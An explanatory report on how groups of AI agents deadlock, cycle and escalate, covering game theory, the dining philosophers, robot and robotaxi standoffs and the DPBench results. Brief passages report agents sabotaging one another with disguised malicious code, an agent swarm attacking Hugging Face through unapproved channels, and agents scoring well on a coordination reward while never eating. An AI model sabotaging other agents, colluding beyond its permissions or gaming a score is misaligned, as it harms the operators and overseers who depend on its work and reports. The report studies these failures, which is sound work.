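# Deadlock and Escalation Among Three or More Interacting AI Agents

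## Deadlock, cycling and escalation: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal. Today it is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools that let it run code, send messages or spend money. It can also be a robot, or a player in a mathematical model. When several agents work in the same place, each reacts to the others, and together they can produce an outcome that none of them intended. They can get stuck (deadlock), repeat the same series of actions (cycling) or provoke each other into a worsening conflict (escalation). All of this can happen between two agents, but it is harder to work out what changes when a third joins them.

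The simplest arrangement for thinking about this is a response ring: A reacts to B, B reacts to C, and C reacts to A.

### Four ways a ring can go wrong

Suppose agents A, B and C are building software together. A will write the database once B posts a design for the interface. B won't post the design until C posts the tests, and C can't write the tests without knowing what A's database looks like. Each instruction is sensible alone, but together they produce deadlock, a state in which every agent in a group waits for another member of the group, so none can proceed. The theory of this kind of circular waiting is older than AI agents.

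In a livelock, unlike a deadlock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. Suppose three delivery robots meet at a junction. Each watches one of the others, going forward if that robot is standing still and backing off and stopping if it moves. All three are standing still at first, so they all go forward. Each then sees a moving robot, backs off and stops. The cycle repeats, and no parcel gets through.

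The robots are trapped because they are identical. The remedy is symmetry breaking, which makes otherwise identical agents act differently by chance (each waits a random number of seconds), by rule (the lowest serial number goes first) or by agreement. Agents that run on the same language model can be surprisingly alike. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name.

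Three assistants each book a weekly gym session for their owner, in the morning or the evening. A's owner wants to train with B's, B's owner wants to train with C's, and C's owner wants to avoid A's. That last relation is a reversed link, a place in a response ring where an agent wants to do the opposite of the agent it reacts to. Everyone starts in the morning. C moves to the evening to avoid A, B follows C, and A follows B. A and C are now together again, so C moves back to the morning, B follows, and then A follows. After six changes, everyone is back where they began. This is a best-response cycle, a sequence of one-agent improvements that returns to its starting point. The changes never stop, even though each one makes the assistant that moves better off and two of the three owners have what they want at every point.

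Escalation is a sequence in which each agent responds to the others with a stronger or more harmful action than before. Suppose the three agents share a computer that runs the highest-priority job first, and each sets its priority one step above that of the agent it watches. B picks 1, A sees B's 1 and picks 2, C sees A's 2 and picks 3, and B sees C's 3 and picks 4. Once they reach the maximum priority, the next step up is to shut down another agent's job.

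Runaway growth can occur with only two agents. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) describes how two booksellers let software set their prices for an out-of-print book on fly genetics. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, so its program kept its price at 99.83% of the other's. The other seller was content to charge more, and its program kept its price at 127% of the first's. Neither rule looks dangerous by itself, but together they raise the price by about 27% in each full round of repricing, so a book at $1 million passes $23 million within fourteen rounds. The listing reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed.

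### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theory lets us state these stories exactly. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) defines a game as a set of players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each player. A strategy specifies what the player will do in every situation that can arise in the game. If everyone moves once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is just a choice of action. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for a player, with higher numbers for the outcomes the player would choose. Saying that an agent "wants" something therefore means only that its payoff is higher when that thing happens.

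Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. Nachbar points out that game theory allows for altruistic and spiteful players, since their payoffs can include their concern for others. During escalation, an agent that accepts a loss to hurt a rival may be making a mistake, or it may have a goal that rewards the harm, and it is often impossible to tell which from its behaviour alone.

Matching pennies is a useful first example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly choose heads or tails. Even wins a penny from Odd if the choices match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. Each cell shows Even's payoff and then Odd's.

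| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Even plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. Even's best response to heads is to play heads too, while Odd's is to play tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The University of Chicago's *Game Theory Key Terms* equivalently describes it as a set in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

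No cell of the table passes that test. From heads-heads, Odd switches to tails and gains 2. Even follows to tails, Odd goes back to heads, and Even follows again, which returns them to heads-heads after four moves. A best-response cycle therefore needs only two players. Matching pennies is the smallest ring with a reversed link, since Even wants to copy Odd and Odd wants to differ from Even.

An equilibrium does exist if the players may randomise. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability *q*. Even then expects *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Unless these are equal, Even should always play the better one, and Odd can then exploit that. They are equal only at *q* = ½, where Even expects 0 from either choice. The same reasoning holds for Odd, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails with probability ½ each. A rule that assigns probabilities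 to actions is called a mixed strategy. John Nash proved that, under certain restrictions on strategies and payoffs, every game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* presents this result alongside a game of this kind.

That result guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that agents who adjust to one another step by step will reach one, which depends on the learning dynamics. An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome. If work done out of order is useless and uses resources, each of the three software agents does best to wait while the others wait, so the frozen project is a Nash equilibrium. By contrast, no fixed choice of sessions satisfies all three gym assistants, so at least one always has a reason to switch.

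### What "deadlock" leaves out

In this report, talks are deadlocked when each side must wait for the other before it can act, as when each has orders to reply only after the other has made an opening offer. In everyday speech, the word often covers talks that have stalled for other reasons. Suppose a seller asks for 100, a buyer offers 80, and neither gives way. This is not a deadlock in the sense used here, because either could accept the other's figure at any moment. One of them may even be happy with the stalemate, perhaps because another bidder is waiting. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explain how such breakdowns happen between parties who would both gain from a deal. Neither knows what the other would accept, so each weighs a better price against the risk of refusal, and sometimes their demands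 turn out to be incompatible, which can cause large losses.

Textbooks add to the confusion by using the name "Deadlock" for a two-player game in which no one is stuck waiting for anyone else. Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so self-interest leads both to defect, which leaves them better off than if both had cooperated.

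### What a third agent might change

Three agents can interact in ways that two can't. Each of these ways could plausibly make a group calmer or more volatile, and we need models and experiments to find out whether they matter in practice.

One difference is the route a reaction takes. In a pair, if A pushes B, B's reaction comes straight back to A. In the ring, A's push moves C, C's reaction moves B, and B's reaction then reaches A, who may mistake it for a new provocation and push again. The longer route also gives the conflict more places to die out. If C responds at half strength or ignores A altogether, less comes back than A sent out.

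A coalition is a subset of the agents that act together against, or without, the rest. Two agents can only act separately or together, but three can also form any of three pairs, each of which leaves one agent out. A pair might gang up on the third agent, or two agents might arm themselves because each fears that the other two will combine. But an agent that expects the other two to unite against any aggressor has a reason not to attack. The study of three-way standoffs and alliances is largely about which of these effects is stronger.

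The last possibility is that a third agent makes it harder to know whom to blame. If A's files disappear and B is the only other agent, A has one suspect, though the cause may instead be a disk failure or A's own mistake. Adding C gives A two suspects. Hammond and colleagues discuss a related difficulty called credit assignment, in which it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result when several agents are learning at once. Agents can also create the confusion deliberately. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program, they began to sabotage one another, in some cases with malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The victim of such sabotage may retaliate against the wrong agent and start a second conflict, or it may hold back because it isn't sure who was responsible.

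Evidence for any of this has to come from comparisons, and good comparisons are rarer than striking examples. Every episode of Anthropic's sabotage experiment had three agents, so the results don't show how much of the fighting was due to the third. Two agents with the same incompatible instructions might have fought just as hard. Adding an agent also tends to add work and leave less computing power for each, and either change could cause trouble even without rings, coalitions or mistaken blame.

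### Why the question arises now

Until recently, most AI systems interacted with people or worked alone. Hammond and colleagues expect that to change because the technology is improving and spreading into areas such as finance and military planning, agents that act and adapt without a human in the loop have a competitive advantage, and agents will meet more often as their numbers grow. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, worries that these interactions will make it harder to predict how the effects of cyber incidents cascade and escalate.

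Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have exactly the same objective but fail to align their behaviour. Members of a team that wins or loses together meet this condition, but two agents competing for a single prize do not, even though both want it. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared lake. Collusion is a separate category for undesirable cooperation, such as price-fixing at the expense of customers.

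They illustrate miscoordination with a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the failures were probably due more to the clashing conventions than to weak reasoning, since the copies without the training rarely failed.

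The three software agents waiting for one another are a case of miscoordination, provided they all want the same finished product. The priority race on the shared computer is a case of conflict, because all three could have had the same order of jobs at lower settings without anyone's job being shut down. Cycling fits neither category. Hammond and colleagues list it among the "destabilising dynamics" that can lead to several kinds of failure, but a cycle can also be harmless. In matching pennies, no outcome counts as conflict by their definition, because one player can never gain without the other losing.

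Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to decrease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, though split-second decisions may remain a problem. They are less hopeful about conflict, because it comes from the agents' goals and more capable agents may do more damage. If they are right, deadlock among agents on the same team should become rarer as models improve, but escalation between agents with different goals may not.

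Much may depend on how agents are trained. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) reviews a year in which the most prominent cases involved too much cooperation. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through unapproved channels. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger. Training agents to work under an orchestrator may make them too ready to defer to other agents, while training them in competition may teach them to exploit and threaten. He suggests that even training that only makes agents harder to exploit could make them more committed to whatever goal they currently have.

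## Deadlock: agents waiting for one another in a circle

Agents that reason well and share a goal can still deadlock, because deadlock depends on what each agent holds and which agents it waits for. Engineers first met the problem when computers began to run several programs at once and the programs had to share disks, printers and files. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), the standard analysis, lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur.

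### The four conditions

Suppose three coding agents share a project. A has locked the database file and needs the interface file. B has locked the interface file and needs the test file. C has locked the test file and needs the database file. None of them will release its file until it has finished, so none of them ever finishes. All four conditions are present:

1. Mutual exclusion: agents claim exclusive control of what they need. A can't edit the interface file while B has it.
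2. Hold and wait: agents keep what they already have while they wait for more.
3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource from an agent before that agent has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: the agents form a circle in which each holds something that its neighbour is asking for.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the group can proceed. If agents can share files, A can open the interface file while B is using it. If agents may wait only while they hold nothing, the agent holding the file A needs isn't waiting, so it will finish and release the file. If A can take the interface file from B, A finishes and releases both files. If there is no circle, the line of waiting agents ends at one that isn't waiting. That agent finishes and frees the one behind it, and so on up the line.

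This last argument holds only if the agent at the end of the line finishes. If it crashes with a file locked, the agents behind it stop too, but this isn't a deadlock because they aren't waiting for one another in a circle.

Deadlock becomes unavoidable before the agents stop. Suppose two programs both need a disk and a file, and one takes the disk first while the other takes the file first. Once each has its first item, deadlock is certain, though both may keep running for some time before they ask for the second. Monitoring for stopped agents will therefore detect the problem too late to prevent it.

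### Drawing who waits for whom

A wait-for graph shows the circle with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. In the example, the arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating agents with a language model, includes a module that searches this graph for circles at every frame and calls for a new plan when it finds one. The agents can also wait for events, such as an enemy coming into view. Those waits add no arrows, so the search won't catch an agent waiting for something that never happens.

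If every agent in a group is waiting for another member, there must be a circle somewhere, because following the chain from each agent to the one it waits for eventually leads back to an agent already visited. In a group of two, the circle includes both agents, but in a larger group it may leave some out. If each of three agents waits for exactly one of the others, there are eight possible patterns. In two of them, all three agents form a single circle, running in one direction or the other. In the remaining six, two agents wait for each other and the third waits for one of them. Shutting down that third agent leaves the pair stuck, whereas shutting down any member of a three-agent circle and releasing what it holds frees the other two.

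A circle proves a deadlock only if nothing outside it could give its agents what they are waiting for. Suppose A is using one of two identical test servers and waits for a file that B holds, while B waits for either server. A and B form a circle, but when C finishes its job on the other server, B can take that server and no longer has to wait for A. Coffman and colleagues point out that when resources are interchangeable in this way, a circle is necessary for deadlock but no longer sufficient.

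### The dining philosophers

The best-known illustration of deadlock comes from *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers do nothing but think and eat. Each has a fixed place at the table and needs two forks to eat the spaghetti served there, but shares one fork with each neighbour.

Suppose every philosopher follows the same program: think, pick up the left fork as soon as it is free, pick up the right fork as soon as it is free, eat, and put both forks down. The program ensures that two neighbours never eat at the same time. It works if one philosopher gets hungry well before the others. But if all five get hungry at once, each picks up the left fork and then waits for the right fork, which a neighbour is holding. The wait-for graph is a circle of five arrows. A system with this flaw can run for a long time before bad timing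 exposes it.

Dijkstra points out that a single operation for picking up both forks, or neither, would prevent this, since no philosopher would then hold one fork while waiting for the other. A philosopher could still starve while the group as a whole makes steady progress, because if the two neighbours eat in overlapping shifts, at least one of the forks that philosopher needs is always in use.

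### Why likeness matters more than number

A short calculation, which isn't Dijkstra's, shows how much of the risk of deadlock comes from the philosophers all doing the same thing. Suppose that *N* agents sit around the table, and at the same moment each reaches for the left or right fork with equal chance. If they all go left, or all go right, each gets one fork and they are stuck. Otherwise, two neighbours somewhere reach for the same fork and only one gets it, which leaves another fork free. Two of the 2^*N* equally likely combinations therefore cause immediate deadlock, so its probability is 2/2^*N*. That is 1/2 for two agents, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five.

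By this measure, adding a third agent halves the chance of deadlock, assuming the agents choose independently and have no common preference. If each goes left with probability *p*, the chance that they all choose the same side is *p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table compares agents that each flip a fair coin, agents that each go left with 90% probability, and agents that all follow the same fixed rule, such as "left fork first".

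| Number of agents | Fair coin each | Each goes left 90% of the time | Same fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 100% |

Ten agents with the shared leaning are more likely to deadlock at the first step than three that toss fair coins. With a fixed rule, the number of agents makes no difference. This matters for copies of a single language model, which may lean the same way without any contact with one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests such models on Dijkstra's problem.

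The calculation covers only the first step, and agents that avoid deadlock there can still deadlock later. Suppose A and B reach left and C reaches right, so A and C reach for the same fork. If A gets it, B and C can both reach the remaining fork. If B takes that fork, B eats. If C takes it, each agent holds one fork, and they deadlock at the second step.

### Robots that block one another

Agents that differ from one another can also deadlock. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) studies robots that each head for a goal at a speed proportional to the distance left. At every instant, a robot's controller changes this velocity only as much as needed to keep the robot a safe distance from the others. A robot is deadlocked if the resulting velocity is zero and it hasn't reached its goal.

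Two of these robots start on a straight line, each with its goal on the far side of the other. Both drive straight ahead at first, then the safety rule begins to restrain one and later the other. The gap between them shrinks towards the minimum safe distance, and they stop. Grover and colleagues prove that this always happens from such a start, even if one robot's controller is much more aggressive than the other's. To get past, a robot would have to move sideways, but the pull of the goal and the push of the safety rule both act along the line. A difference between agents helps only if it affects the choice that is blocking them. Similarly, having one philosopher eat faster wouldn't help if that philosopher still picked up the left fork first.

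In the three-robot case, the robots start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal directly across the centre. They stay in a triangle, which shrinks until they are all at the safe distance from one another and stop. The proof assumes identical controllers, so it leaves open whether different ones would have prevented the deadlock.

These robots don't quite fit the definition of deadlock, because they could physically back up, just as a philosopher could put down a fork. They are stuck only because the rules they follow never produce the move that would free them.

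*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, an earlier paper by the same team (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), shows that in a pair, either both robots are in deadlock or neither is. With three, two may block each other while the third drives on. If all three are stuck, either every pair is at the minimum safe distance, or one robot stands between the other two at that distance from each. Any of the three can be in the middle, so there are four arrangements in which all three are stuck, compared with one for two robots. Simulations found 18 for four robots.

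Deadlock doesn't necessarily become more likely with each extra robot, since a possible arrangement may hardly ever occur. For two robots, the stuck states make up a vanishingly small share of all possible states. The team's real wheeled robots would get stuck only if they were perfectly aligned at the start. This was so hard to arrange that the experiments on escaping deadlock began by assuming the robots were already in one.

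A small random push would get the robots moving, but the controllers that caused the deadlock would then take over again and might cause another. Grover and colleagues instead make the robots circle one another at the safe distance until they have changed places, and then head for their goals. They prove that this works for two robots, describe the extension to three as trivial, and leave four or more to future work. The robots must all turn the same way, so identical behaviour helps here, as it does when drivers all keep to the right, although it causes trouble when agents need to make different choices, as the philosophers do.

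### A standoff in San Francisco

On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo cars stopped on a San Francisco street in what a resident called a "standoff". According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the company said that two of them had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. The third was coming downhill and couldn't get through. This may only have been a chain of cars waiting for a human, although it looks like a deadlock.

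In a circular deadlock, each car would drive off if the other two vanished. The third car presumably would have, since the road ahead would be clear. The two that had touched are harder to judge. SFist describes a video in which one car announces, "I can't move at the moment, but help is on the way." Waymo's statement, quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, says a roadside team recovered the vehicles and drove them back to the depot manually. Both details suggest that at least one car was waiting for people and would have stayed put on an empty street. But Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* reports that after a worker backed up the sideways car, the other began to drive itself away before stopping again, so it may have been waiting only for its neighbour to move.

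The cars were most likely waiting in a chain, with the third car waiting for the pair and at least one of the pair waiting for a human. The pair could also have formed a small circle, each blocking the other's way out, and there isn't enough detail in the reports about why each car stopped to rule this out. Either way, the third car played no part in trapping the first two, but it made the obstruction worse by blocking a man who had just driven out of his garage.

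Coffman and colleagues give the example of four cars at the corners of a square, each needing the space that the next one occupies. They count this as deadlock on the assumption that no outside agent can remove a car. A roadside team is such an agent, so whether stranded robotaxis meet the "no preemption" condition depends on whether you count that team.

Several agents can stop at the same time without being deadlocked. Two weeks after the standoff, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping mid-ride across the city. The simplest explanation is a common cause, which wouldn't require any car to have been waiting for another. Standoffs can also be temporary. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that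 sat motionless at a junction until one turned right, apparently without help.

Deadlocks between cars may be harder to resolve in mixed fleets, because two companies would have to agree on which car backs up first, while a single company can decide this for its whole fleet. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a November 2026 incident in which a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between it and another Waymo.

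### Waiting for approval

Agents can deadlock without competing for any object. Suppose A won't approve B's plan until C approves A's, C won't approve A's until B approves C's, and B won't approve C's until A approves B's. The four conditions still apply if we treat an approval as a resource. Only one agent can give it, that agent withholds it while waiting for another approval, no other agent can force it to approve, and the waits form a circle.

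The effect of adding a third agent depends on the approval rule. If each agent needs approval from both of the others, the third is one more agent that can block progress. If approval from either is enough, a third agent that is willing to approve first can free two agents that are waiting for each other.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to prevent such circles. An agent that asks another a question sleeps until it gets a response. If the agent it asks is also asleep, the question wakes that agent and cancels its wait. A new arrow in the wait-for graph therefore always points to an agent with no outgoing arrows, so it cannot complete a circle.

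But this rule can't make the agents agree. A asks B for approval and goes to sleep. B wakes up, replies that A must approve first, and goes to sleep. A wakes up and asks B again. One of them is always awake, so there is no deadlock, but they are in a livelock.

### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies work by removing one of the four conditions. Mutual exclusion is the hardest to remove. Coffman and colleagues note that several programs can share a file only while none of them is changing it. Coding agents can each work on a separate copy, but somebody then has to reconcile the copies. Hold and wait is easier to remove, by making each agent request everything it needs at the start. But some of those resources may then sit unused for long periods while other agents need them.

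Circular wait cannot occur if all agents take resources in the same fixed order. If the philosophers' forks are numbered from 0 to 4, each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered fork first. Four of them start on the same side, and the one between forks 4 and 0 starts on the other. In a circular wait, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one, so the numbers would have to rise all the way around the circle and return to the first, which is impossible. IBM used a fixed order in part of its OS/360 operating system, though programs could still create a circle by requesting resources through another route. The method works only if every agent follows the order, and it is awkward for an agent that decides what to do as it goes. If the agent has taken fork 3 and then finds that it needs fork 1, it must put fork 3 down and start again.

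Another option is to limit how many agents can compete. Indiana University course notes describe a rule that lets only *N* − 1 philosophers at a time try for *N* forks. Even if each of them picks up one fork, one is left over, and a philosopher next to it can pick it up and eat. The philosophers can all still run the same program, but someone has to control access to the table, and somebody always has to wait outside.

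Symmetry breaking lets everyone compete but makes them act differently. A fixed priority is simple, but the agent at the bottom of the list may wait forever if the others are always busy. Dijkstra rules out fixed priorities in a related problem, where two or more programs must take turns, by requiring that the solution treat them all alike. For robots whose paths cross, a slight change in speed can be enough. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) has robots that are about to reach the same point together adjust their speeds so that one gets there first. That wouldn't help Grover and colleagues' two robots, which have to swap places along a single line. Agents can also negotiate. In *GameChat* (2025), two robots on their way to a hospital and a grocery store deadlock when they can't communicate, but when they can, they agree that the more urgent errand goes first. Negotiating takes time and relies on honesty,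 since a robot that exaggerated its urgency could always go first.

Preemption means taking a resource from an agent that is still using it. This causes little disruption if the agent can resume where it left off, as a program can when it briefly loses the processor, but it can be very disruptive if the agent loses its work. One approach is to let deadlocks happen, search for a circle of waiting agents, and then shut down those that can be interrupted with the least disruption. However, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on robot fleets, describes how clearing one deadlock can create another, and clearing that one can bring back the first.

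A system can also refuse any request that might lead to deadlock later. Each agent declares in advance the most it could need, and the system grants a request only if there would still be some order in which every agent could finish. This method, called the Banker's Algorithm, sometimes refuses requests that would have done no harm. A University of Virginia course reading says its writer knows of no use of it in modern software. Fixed rules are far more common there, and operating systems that can't rely on them more often detect the deadlock, kill a program and restart it.

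Timeouts need no graph or central controller. An agent that has waited past a set limit gives up what it holds and tries again later. But the agent can't tell a deadlocked neighbour from a slow one. If the limit is too short, agents throw away work when they only needed to wait longer, and if it is too long, they sit idle.

Timeouts can also turn deadlock into livelock. If all five philosophers pick up their left forks, wait ten minutes, put them down, wait another ten minutes and pick them up again, they can repeat this forever. Dijkstra calls such behaviour "After you"-"After you" blocking, and shows how it can happen with two programs that share a counter. To enter a section of code that only one may use at a time, a program adds 1 to the counter and goes in if the result is 1. Otherwise it subtracts 1 and tries again. It also subtracts 1 when it leaves. Suppose A is inside when B tries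 and gets 2. A leaves, but comes back before B has subtracted its 1, so A gets 2 as well. With unlucky timing, they can now take turns subtracting and adding, while the counter moves between 1 and 2 and nobody gets in.

Random waits are the usual solution, because one philosopher will soon reach for a second fork while the others are still waiting. Choosing a side at random also helps. The probability that three agents all choose the same side ten times in a row is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, compared with about one in a thousand for two agents. This works only if the agents' choices are random and independent.

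Approvals are the hardest case for timeouts. If silence counts as a no, agents waiting for one another will time out, ask again and make no progress. If it counts as a yes, the work goes ahead without the check that the approval was meant to provide.

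## How often language-model agents deadlock, and what prevents it

Language models can describe the dining philosophers problem and explain how to avoid deadlock. DPBench, a benchmark by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, tests whether copies of one model avoid deadlock when each plays one of the philosophers.

### The dining table as a test

At each step, an agent can pick up its left fork, pick up its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. It knows only which forks it holds and whether its two forks are free. An agent with both forks eats for one step. The program then puts the forks back, and the agent is hungry again. The agents' instructions are to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible between them and share the meals fairly. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and each condition has 20 or 30 episodes.

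In simultaneous mode, all the agents choose at the same time, based on the same state of the table. In sequential mode, they take turns, so each can react to what the previous agents did.

The program stops the episode and records a deadlock as soon as every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork. An agent could still have put its fork down, so the count may include some jams that would have cleared. The deadlock rate also includes timeouts, in which the group runs out of steps without reaching that state. Timeouts presumably include only episodes in which the group had stalled, because every episode that avoids that state runs to step 30, yet some conditions have a deadlock rate of 0%.

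These are the rates for five agents that can't send messages. The interval is the range of underlying rates that fits the sample reasonably well.

| Model | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | 95% interval | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0% |
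| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0% |

When they acted at the same time, all five models deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, though GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with the random agents' interval.

A transcript from an episode with three copies of GPT-5.2 shows how agents can deadlock. At step 4, each copy noted that both its forks were free, reasoned that a consistent order would help, and picked up its right fork, which caused a deadlock. The copies recalled the fixed-order remedy but misapplied it, because it requires one philosopher to start on the opposite side from the rest.

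### What brought the rate down

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the instructions and communication for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate. All these results are for five agents acting at once.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| No goals in the instructions | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 0.15 |
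| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |

The large gap between one round of messages and three is probably due to timing. With one round, an agent sends its message as it acts, so its neighbours read the message a step too late. With three rounds, the agents exchange plans and replies before any of them picks up a fork, so an agent that learns its neighbour is also about to reach left can still change its plan.

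Late messages may even make deadlock more likely. One round of them raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65%, and its agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time. The other four models' deadlock rates changed less, some up and some down, by amounts that could easily be chance.

Under the fixed order, even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left. They can't then all hold the fork on the same side, so no circle of waiting agents can form. This rule also produced the most meals. All 20 episodes had the same throughput, which works out to 22 meals in 30 steps, so they are closer to one result repeated than to 20 independent trials.

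The advice to sometimes wait also eliminated deadlock, but the group ate only 0.28 meals per step, slightly less than the 0.30 eaten by agents choosing at random.

### Why ten agents deadlocked less than five

With ten agents instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 76.7% to 16.7%. Deadlock at a round table requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, so one agent holding none or two prevents it, and a larger group has more agents who might do so. This probably explains the drop better than improved coordination does, since the rate under random play, which involves no coordination, also fell, from 13.3% to 0%.

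As a rough estimate, suppose that at every step each agent independently has the same chance *q* of holding only the fork that would complete the circle. The chance of deadlock per step is then *q*^*N*. With five agents, a 90% deadlock rate over 30 steps implies a chance of about 7.4% per step. With ten agents, the chance per step is 7.4% squared, or about 0.55%, which adds up to 15% over 30 steps. The observed 10% is well within the margin of error. For Llama, the same method predicts 6%, which is too low, but the observed rate still fell by most of the predicted amount.

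The calculation also works for fewer agents. Starting from the 25% deadlock rate for five, it predicts 85% for three, and an earlier version of the DPBench paper reports that three copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes. Hasan and BusiReddyGari later dropped the three-agent condition because even random play deadlocked about 60% of the time, so it did little to separate good strategies from bad ones. DPBench has no two-agent condition, but by this reasoning two agents would deadlock even more often than three.

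The larger groups ate more. Ten copies of Gemini ate 0.11 meals per agent per step, compared with 0.03 for five. This increase doesn't show that they coordinated better, because each agent could have been behaving much as in the smaller groups.

### Waiting with the forks on the table

Claude Opus 4.5's 60% in sequential mode looks odd, since taking turns should make the problem easier. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute it to a strong tendency to wait when it is unclear what to do. The agents pass one after another until the episode runs out of time.

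An agent that passes while its forks are free could eat if it picked them up, so this failure differs from the philosophers' circle. Most of Claude's sequential "deadlocks" were stalls of this kind, so the 60% shouldn't count as evidence that Claude is prone to circular waiting. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think more randomness in the model's choices, or an instruction not to wait, would probably lower the rate.

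### A high score without a single meal

The confusion between avoiding deadlock and getting something done becomes more serious when it enters a score. In June 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested newer models with a different version of the game. The agents take turns in a shuffled order for five rounds, and each can see who holds its forks. The score for an episode is

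reward = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × unfairness − 0.1 × idleness.

The first term is 1 if the group avoids deadlock and 0 if it doesn't. Throughput is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, unfairness is the variance in meals between agents, and idleness is the share of actions that are deliberate waits.

| Model, five agents | Deadlock | Throughput | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
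| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 0.076 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 0.088 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0.057 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.020 | 0.128 |

The Mistral agents never ate, but they outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, whose agents did eat. Mistral's agents avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes, which earned them an average of 0.833, and they lost 0.006 for idleness. With ten or fifteen agents, Mistral had the highest score. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0 because the software couldn't read any of its commands, so its agents did nothing.

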